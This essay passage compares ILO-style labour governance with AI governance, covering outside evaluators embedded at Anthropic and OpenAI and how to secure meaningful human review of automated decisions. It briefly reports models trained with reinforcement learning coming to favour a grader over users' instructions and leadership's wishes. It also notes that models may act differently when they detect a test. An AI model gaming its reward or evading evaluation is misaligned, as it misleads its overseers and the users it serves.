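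UNESCO has gone further than the OECD in examining individual countries. It works with willing governments to assess their laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure. Chile was among the first to complete an assessment, in 2023. The assessment recommended that Chile update its data protection and cybersecurity laws. In 2024 the government revised its national AI policy and sent Congress a bill to regulate AI, and Congress passed a new data protection law.

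The assessment probably influenced the revised policy, which followed soon afterwards and covered the same subjects. It deserves little credit for the data protection law, because Congress had been considering that bill since 2017. Chile also volunteered for the assessment, and a government that invites UNESCO to find gaps in its AI policy is more likely than most to have been planning to fill them. Even a long list of such reforms would therefore be weak evidence of how assessments would affect governments that don't volunteer.

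### Who writes a model's values

A model's behaviour depends more directly on documents that companies write, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. These are much more detailed than anything governments have agreed. They cover, for instance, what a model should do when a user asks for something dangerous or when instructions conflict.

Outsiders have had some say in how AI companies want their models to behave. Anthropic's 2023 constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. That year, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules in an experiment run by the company. Roughly half of the ideas in the resulting document overlapped with Anthropic's own, and the company trained a test model on the public's version. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts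 and Claude models. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in various countries how models should behave, compared their answers with its Model Spec, and changed some passages.

Participants in these exercises could give their views but had no binding vote. The company chose whom to ask and which answers to adopt, and it could rewrite the document afterwards. At the ILO, employers' and workers' delegates can defeat a text they oppose, but a company could adopt a clause in a constitution even if a thousand survey respondents all objected to it.

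Publishing a value also doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for producing answers a grader scores highly. As that training went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader preferred over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. This resembles the gap between labour law on paper and in practice, except that the gap may remain even when the company is sincerely trying to close it. Outsiders need access to the training to detect such a gap, and until recently few had it.

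### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each leading AI company give outside evaluators continuous, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing it first. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them with the supervisors who work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage and answers its title's question with an unqualified no. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a pledge similar to Amodei's the same month.

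Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work. It also mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require certain redactions.

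This was a change from earlier practice. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their strongest internal models, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that each company approved which non-public information could appear in it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic block the review altogether, though Anthropic did not block it or remove any text.

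Under the new terms, METR published a study on 5 November of how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions had affected the evidence behind them.

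The old terms look better if judged by the number of redactions, but under them the evaluators had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report. Once they could see how the company worked, they had far more confidential material to redact. The redactions still have a drawback, because readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they cannot examine, and outsiders cannot check whether publishing a particular figure would have helped a competitor.

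The access did produce a disagreement that the public would probably not have heard about otherwise. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A similar dispute over the meaning of an ILO Convention could go to the International Court of Justice, whereas Anthropic wrote this threshold and has the final say on whether it has crossed it.

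OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reasonably compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

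Transluce has published its conditions in the most detail. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff have six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and can read the models' raw reasoning. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the individual evaluators and decides on requests for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious limit because a company's strongest models may spend months in internal use before anyone else sees them. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

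The rules on talking to staff have drawn the most criticism. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to people outside the list, that the field had no standards yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

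Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can verify it independently. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that it may disclose any refusal to confirm. The rule protects OpenAI from having rumours published as fact, but it makes employees less useful as witnesses. In Uzbekistan, the ILO's interviewers spoke to cotton pickers without officials present and did not need the government to confirm the answers.

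The evaluators' best protection is their right to describe these limits. OpenAI agreed to this in Apollo's pilot, and by 18 November Apollo had outlined the limits on its contact with employees. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo says OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users. Critics, customers and legislators can now ask OpenAI why. Ma's research on the ILO suggests that such information has an effect only if an audience with some power over the company acts on it.

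Gyges doubts that arrangements of this kind can check a company at all. Gyges argued in September that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to people at AI companies, and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR acknowledges the social ties and that it shares a building with some AI company staff. Its November reviews count somewhat against the charge that it is too close to be critical, since it published both the redactions and its doubts about the threshold, but the objection about authority is harder to answer.

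Labour inspectors have powers that the evaluators at AI companies lack. Under the ILO's Labour Inspection Convention of 1947, inspectors are public officials who may enter a workplace without notice at any hour, and in cases of imminent danger they can have measures ordered with immediate effect. They must keep the source of any complaint confidential. They must also keep the employer's trade secrets, even after they leave the job, so commercial secrecy does not in itself prevent inspection. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can see things that most labour inspectors would struggle to understand, but they are there at the companies' invitation and cannot order anybody to stop.

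### How close this comes to the 1998 Declaration

The AI agreements already share much of what made the Declaration possible. Governments with very different politics have accepted a fairly short list of values and left the details open. In 2019 the G20, which includes the United States and China, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. UNESCO's Recommendation comes closest to the Declaration because it has nearly universal support and calls for periodic reports from governments but carries no penalties.

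UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is not binding. The ILO's 1998 Declaration on Fundamental Principles and Rights at Work could base an obligation on the ILO's Constitution, which every member had already accepted. No organisation has a founding treaty that commits its members to human oversight of AI or to explaining automated decisions, so nobody can yet argue that membership obliges states to do either.

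The larger difference is that the labour treaties already existed when governments adopted the Declaration. The one on forced labour was 68 years old. A government that endorsed the abolition of child labour could look up the minimum age in a Convention and read what the experts had told other countries about it. The ILO could also campaign for governments to ratify the treaties. With AI, governments agreed on the principles first. The treaties behind those principles are a Council of Europe treaty and Convention No. 193, which covers platforms, and neither is in force.

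Michael Santoro and Brewer Stone would say this understates existing law. In *AI at Work Is a Global Governance Stress Test*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they argue that human rights treaties, ILO Conventions and national labour codes already require much of what AI principles recommend, and that the task is to connect the two. For example, an employer might have to assess a system's effects on workers before using it, and a court would presume a dismissal unlawful if the employer had not. They are largely right about work, since most countries prohibit discriminatory dismissal whether a manager or a program makes the decision. Their approach is less useful for values that concern the model itself, because no labour code specifies how honest a model must be or when its developer must stop training it.

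## Whether the three-party method can be transferred to AI

An AI organisation on the ILO's model would give votes to governments, AI companies and the people AI affects. Governments and companies could choose their delegates quickly, but choosing delegates for the third group would be harder. Union officials at the ILO answer to members who can vote them out, but no organisation's members include everyone whose loan applications, medical scans or job applications go through software.

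### Who would speak for the people affected

Unions are the strongest candidates where employers use AI. Their members elect their leaders, and the members who work with a system know what it does in practice. But patients and benefit claimants have no vote in those elections, and they may want different things than union members do. A radiologists' union might insist that a doctor check every scan, while patients might prefer a faster result if the software made no more mistakes than a doctor.

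Consumer groups test products and take up complaints, which would help people who buy AI services. But many people affected by these services don't buy them. For example, a landlord buys tenant-screening software, and the rejected tenant has no contract with the company that built it.

Digital rights groups often have the most technical knowledge. Privacy International and its partners found gaps in the draft platform work Convention that a driver might notice only after losing an account. But few of these groups have a mass membership, and many depend on grants. The Ford Foundation's *A Seat at the Table, a Voice on the Floor* recommends that philanthropists pay for grassroots labour networks to have permanent representation at ILO sessions. This would help groups that cannot afford to attend sessions in Geneva, but they would then have to satisfy a funder as well as their members.

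A citizens' assembly chooses its members at random, so it can include people whom no organisation has recruited. But the members disband afterwards, so they cannot return three years later to complain that a government ignored them. Whoever organises the assembly also chooses the question. Elected politicians are another possibility. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a proposal to add a parliamentary assembly to a UN treaty on AI.

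| Candidate | Source of its mandate | Whom it could speak for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unions | Elections by members | Workers, including those who operate AI systems | No mandate from patients, tenants or claimants |
| Consumer groups | Members or subscribers | People who buy AI products | Weak ties to people who never chose the product |
| Civil society groups | Expertise and a public cause | People with no organisation of their own | No elections, and often little independent income |
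| Citizens' assemblies | Random selection | A cross-section of the public | No permanent organisation to follow up |
| Parliamentarians | General elections | Voters in their country | Often belong to parties that already govern |

The third group would probably have to vary by subject, for example unions for work and patients' organisations for medicine. Governments could exploit this flexibility by inviting friendly groups. The ILO requires governments to choose worker delegates in agreement with the most representative organisations, but that rule works only because unions can count their members.

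Companies would have a representation problem too. A hospital that buys diagnostic software and the developer that sells it each want the other to accept liability for errors. Employers' federations mostly represent businesses that use AI, so the few companies that build the leading models would probably want seats of their own.

### The workers the ILO leaves out

Even at the ILO, many workers have no delegate they chose. Informal workers, such as street vendors and many domestic workers, lack the legal and social protection that comes with a registered job. They make up 60% of workers worldwide, according to the Ford Foundation, and up to 90% in the global South. In *The ILO's Role in Global Governance*, Jakovleski, Jerbi and Biersteker call their lack of representation "untenable in the long run". Unions and employers have used their votes to block wider participation, and in 2002 they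 agreed a resolution reaffirming the traditional structure. The ILO's staff worked on the informal sector anyway, in what one historian called "open non-compliance" with the wishes of the voting groups.

StreetNet International, an alliance of street vendors, wants governments to recognise vendors' organisations as negotiating parties. Its *Advancing Inclusive Social Dialogue for Street Vendors and Informal Economy Workers* (2026) puts its membership at over 800,000 in 56 countries, or about 14,000 per country, which is far too few to outnumber a national union federation. The alliance has been accredited to the Labour Conference since 2004, according to *StreetNet at the 113th International Labour Conference*, so it can attend and lobby. But formal unions usually do the negotiating, and the Ford Foundation warns that this can dilute informal workers' demands. For example, vendors want an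 end to evictions and the confiscation of their goods, which may matter little to a union of office workers.

Platform workers' own groups were in a similar position in 2026. WIEGO, a network that supports informal workers, planned to help them with policy analysis and negotiation during the talks on Convention No. 193. But the employers' and workers' official spokespersons privately settled several of the main clauses on software.

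Defenders of the ILO can reply that other treaty bodies give such groups an even smaller role. Bot Populi points out that the ILO is the only multilateral institution in which workers' and employers' representatives have a formal role in making law. At other bodies, a union federation with millions of members may be only an observer, as StreetNet is at the ILO.

Groups outside the three-party system can also gain a place in it. Domestic workers won a Convention in 2011, and their international federation joined the Council of Global Unions in 2025. Indonesia passed a domestic workers' law in April 2026 without having ratified that Convention. The Ford Foundation says the Convention influenced the law, though the 22-year campaign inside Indonesia probably deserves more credit.

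The reply is a good reason to prefer the ILO's method to a body in which only governments vote. It does not justify excluding informal workers, because the groups that hold votes have defended those votes for decades. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) cites the ILO's failure to reform participation in the 1990s as a warning to anyone designing an AI organisation. One precaution would be to make every non-government seat expire after ten years, so that its holder has to show again whom it represents.

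### Bargaining power without a strike

Unions won their votes in 1919 partly because governments feared strikes and revolution. People affected by AI cannot make a similar threat. Job applicants, for example, cannot put pressure on an employer by refusing to apply, and few of them know who else the same software rejected.

The staff of AI companies have more power, since they are few and hard to replace. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned within days. However, the dispute was over who should run the company, and many employees had a financial stake in it. Their leverage will shrink if AI takes over more of their work. The workers who label training data could strike too, but companies can more easily move that work to another country.

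An institution's rules can give a group leverage that it lacks outside the institution. In 2012, employers refused to agree on a list of cases, which stopped the ILO's Conference Committee from examining any country. Patients' or tenants' groups with a similar veto could hold up an AI agreement without a strike. Such a veto would be hard to get, because governments would have to grant it and companies would demand one too. A right to bring public complaints is easier to win. It gives less power, but courts, journalists and opposition politicians can use what the complaints uncover.

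### Competition between developers and between states

The ILO's economic argument for common rules also applies to AI developers. It is strongest for rules that are cheap to follow and cost everyone about the same, such as a duty to tell people that software made a decision about them.

The comparison with trade is weaker for rules that would slow development. A country that loses textile orders can win them back later, but a government may believe that the first country to build a much more capable AI system will gain a lasting military advantage. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Stafford and colleagues, models a technology race and finds that spending more on safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. In the model, the race is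 especially dangerous when rivals are closely matched. A safety standard might therefore also need to limit the pace of development, and ILO Conventions offer little guidance on how to agree on such a limit.

Rivals will also ask whom an agreement favours. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They argue that the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. Developing countries were similarly suspicious of the social clause. A limit on AI that kept today's leaders ahead would probably meet the same objection.

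### Inspecting a workplace and inspecting a model

A labour inspector can see that a fire exit is locked, but AI evaluators have to infer how a model will behave from its answers to a limited set of tests, and a model that detects a test may behave differently during it. Checking how a company trained a model is harder still. Many treaty proposals assume that chips can measure their own use, or that developers can prove mathematically that they followed the rules during training. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither technique is yet good enough for regulators to rely on.

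In other ways, models are easier to inspect than factories. The ILO's Better Work assessors have to visit each garment factory, whereas AI evaluators can learn something about every copy of a model from one set of tests, and can repeat those tests exactly. The results may not hold for every product that uses the model, since companies can give it different instructions and tools.

Many AI values concern the people around the model more than the model itself. To find out whether people actually review an AI system's decisions, an inspector needs staffing records, a sample of decisions and private conversations with the reviewers. Labour inspectors already do this kind of work, so their methods should transfer well to inspecting how AI is used, but much less well to inspecting how it is trained.

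### Years of negotiation and months between models

The ILO took a little over three years to adopt Convention No. 193 after putting the subject on its agenda, while AI developers release new models every few months. Negotiations also tend to take longer when more parties are involved. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree a 38% cut. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, was founded in 1957 but gained its strongest inspection powers only in 1997.

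The ILO can reach agreement faster when the result isn't binding. In April 2026, governments, employers and workers agreed conclusions on AI in manufacturing after five days of talks, according to the ILO. But a government can ignore such conclusions more easily than it can ignore a Convention.

The slow pace of treaty-making is less of a problem for values that do not depend on the technology. People wanted to be able to appeal against unfair decisions long before computers existed, and a rule that a reviewer must have the time and authority to change the result will work as well for next year's models as for this year's. A test for dangerous capabilities, however, might be out of date within months.

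One solution is to put the principle in a treaty and let a technical committee revise the details. The ILO's 2006 Convention for seafarers has a faster procedure of this kind, in which changes to the detailed rules take effect unless enough governments object. The platform Convention has no such procedure.

### A few companies and one absent state

Twenty companies signed the AI safety commitments made around the Seoul summit, while a labour Convention may have to cover millions of employers. Twenty companies can negotiate in one room, and a small inspectorate could visit them all. But one company's refusal matters more in such a small group, and the members can easily coordinate their votes.

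More companies may also become able to build dangerous systems. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years. An agreement among today's leading companies would therefore need a way to include later entrants. Rules on human review would have to cover many organisations from the start, because banks, hospitals and public agencies already use automated decisions.

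An international organisation can survive without a powerful state, as the ILO did without the United States until 1934 and again from 1977 to 1980. Other countries could still shorten the working day in their own factories. But they would have less control over AI if the United States or China stayed out of an agreement, because they might depend on models built there.

Countries could restrict access to their markets. Trager and colleagues, whose proposal appears in the Institute for Law & AI's review, want an international body to certify each country's AI regulation. Members would put up trade barriers against uncertified countries, and against countries whose supply chains include AI from them. This is close to the social clause, which in the 1990s was aimed at poor countries that needed rich customers. But an AI version would target the countries whose technology everyone else wants,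 so the members might suffer more than their target.

Weakening an agreement to bring in a powerful state is also risky. Cihon and colleagues describe how negotiators diluted the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the country later left anyway. They suggest that dividing a subject into several smaller agreements might allow a reluctant power to accept some of them.

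Many weaker states are missing from AI agreements too. In its 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity*, a United Nations advisory body examined seven international non-UN AI initiatives and found that seven countries were party to all of them and 118 to none. The ILO's near-universal membership is an advantage here, even though its largest members have not ratified some of its main treaties.

### What proposals for AI institutions use as models

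Few people who design international AI institutions look to the ILO. *International AI Institutions* reviews 49 proposals, 35 familiar precedents and 24 less familiar ones, but does not discuss the ILO. The precedents include the UN's climate science panel (the IPCC), the physics laboratory CERN, the civil aviation agency and the IAEA.

Nuclear precedents are especially common. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Belfield for an agency modelled on the IAEA and an agreement on chips modelled on the NPT. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that follows the NPT in leaving many inspection details for later. The World Internet Conference draws on the IAEA, the World Trade Organization and the World Health Organization. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites treaties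 ranging from the naval limits of 1922 to the Paris agreement.

Other plans would begin with information or advice. The Carnegie Council's *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* proposes a global observatory with registries of AI systems and harmful incidents, and a separate function with limited enforcement powers. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, suggest an organisation bringing together the public sector, industry and academics. Bayer (2025), in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, wants the European Union to lead. China proposed its own body in 2025, which was still being formed when *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) was published.

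| Proposal | Main precedent or starting point | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, governance organisation | Civil aviation agency, IAEA, anti-money-laundering task force | Set safety standards and perhaps monitor them |
| Trager and colleagues | National regulators that meet a common standard | Certify countries and restrict trade with the rest |
| Belfield | IAEA and NPT | Oversee advanced AI and chips |
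| Carnegie Council | IPCC | Track systems and incidents |
| Erdélyi and Goldsmith | A discussion forum that could become more formal | Advise governments and develop standards |
| Bayer | EU leadership in regulation | Prevent catastrophe |

Ignoring the ILO makes some sense in proposals to prevent a catastrophe, since controlling chips is more like controlling uranium than setting working hours. The omission matters more in proposals on fairness or human review, where people disagree about what is acceptable and those affected know things that officials do not. Erdélyi and Goldsmith's list of participants has no obvious place for unions or patients. A plan by Gutierrez, also in the Institute for Law & AI's review, would let developers contest official warnings about their systems before an arbitration board. Member states could complain too, but the review mentions no such right for people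 harmed by a system.

Some people consulted for the UN report thought that monitoring and enforcement would first need treaty obligations. The ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association is a partial exception, since its authority over a state comes from ILO membership, whether or not the state has ratified the relevant conventions. A new AI organisation could copy this only if its founding text contained the values it meant to supervise.

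### Human review, from declaration to complaint

Suppose the members of such an organisation adopt a declaration that everyone has the right to "meaningful human review" of automated decisions with serious consequences. In one member state, a welfare agency uses software to decide whose housing benefit to stop. The software stops 40,000 payments a year, and two officials review every case.

The labour record suggests that governments would agree to the principle fairly easily, especially if they feared something stricter, as in 1998. They would fight over the wording. Negotiators on Convention No. 193 dropped even the plain phrase "human review", so the word "meaningful" might be dropped too. The declaration should also cover decisions that software only recommends, which the platform Convention may not cover. The EU's data protection law has a similar weakness, because its main article on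 the subject focuses on decisions based solely on automated processing, as Wolters Kluwer explains.

Next, each government has to report. The government in this example truthfully reports that a person reviews every decision, and its law looks excellent. But two officials, each working 220 seven-hour days a year, have less than five minutes to review each case. If governments reported no better than ILO members do, about a quarter of the reports would be missing, and the rest would describe law better than practice.

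It would help to ask for totals such as how often reviewers reverse automated decisions. Bot Populi suggests publishing such totals, which need not reveal how the software works. In this example, officials reverse 200 of 40,000 decisions a year, or 0.5%. The low rate could mean that the software is accurate or that nobody looks closely. An independent check of 500 random cases finds that the software was wrong in 40, or 8%, which implies about 3,200 mistakes a year, most of which the reviewers are missing.

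An expert committee then concludes that five minutes is too short for a meaningful review. The government replies, much as employers did over the right to strike, that it never agreed to a minimum time. This argument would be much weaker if the declaration had named the experts as its interpreters. Studies of ILO monitoring suggest that the most likely result is a change in the law, perhaps a rule that reviewers must read the whole file, which would change little with only two reviewers.

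A complaint could add evidence that the official report left out. An association of claimants might supply cases of families who lost their homes, and the reviewers' union might show that managers set a target of 90 cases a day. Past freedom of association complaints suggest that complaining improves practice slightly, but a worse agency in a dictatorship might face no complaints.

If the government hired eight more reviewers, each case would get about 23 minutes. The government might well agree to this, since it costs only money. A government that used similar software to cut off its opponents' benefits would probably refuse to reform, as Belarus has refused to do over independent unions.

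### Copying, borrowing or rejecting the model

Copying the ILO in full would mean one organisation for all AI, with three voting groups. People outside government could defeat a text they thought worthless. The greatest danger is that companies would vote on their own regulation. Under the ILO's rules, they would have a quarter of the votes in the full assembly and a third in the committees that write the text. If the third group were weak or divided, companies could probably get looser wording than employers won in 2026. Companies already influence AI rules by lobbying, and voting would at least put their positions on record. However, the private talks over Convention No. 193 show that votes do not guarantee openness.

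Others would reject the three-party method and leave AI to governments and technical specialists. Their argument is most persuasive for training the most advanced models, where inspectors need rare skills and a delay could be dangerous. Cihon and colleagues add that a central organisation that survives but does little can block better efforts.

The case for leaving standards to technical bodies is much less persuasive for AI at work. In *Democracy must set the standard* (Social Europe, 2024), Claes-Mikael Ståhl of the European Trade Union Confederation objects to plans by the International Organization for Standardization for standards on workplace AI and surveillance. Companies often pay to take part in such bodies, and unions are often in the minority. Ståhl wants international agreements on work to be made at the International Labour Organization (ILO). The confederation has an obvious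 interest in that outcome and sponsored the article. Still, engineers' measurements of how closely software monitors workers cannot settle how much monitoring is acceptable.

Borrowing only part of the ILO's method best suits the differences between these cases. Governments could use the ILO itself for AI at work, where unions and employers already have votes, and create a specialist inspectorate for advanced models. For AI in welfare, credit or medicine, they could adopt the parts of the method that do not need a third voting group. Outside organisations could submit evidence and complaints, governments would have to reply, and the agreement would specify who interprets it. Jakovleski and colleagues suggest something similar for informal workers, whose organisations could gain consultative status at the ILO and use it to start some supervisory procedures without a vote.

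Groups that can complain but not vote cannot stop governments from later weakening the text or removing the complaint procedure. But a government might let a claimants' association complain about how it applies its welfare rules, even if it would never give the association a vote on them.
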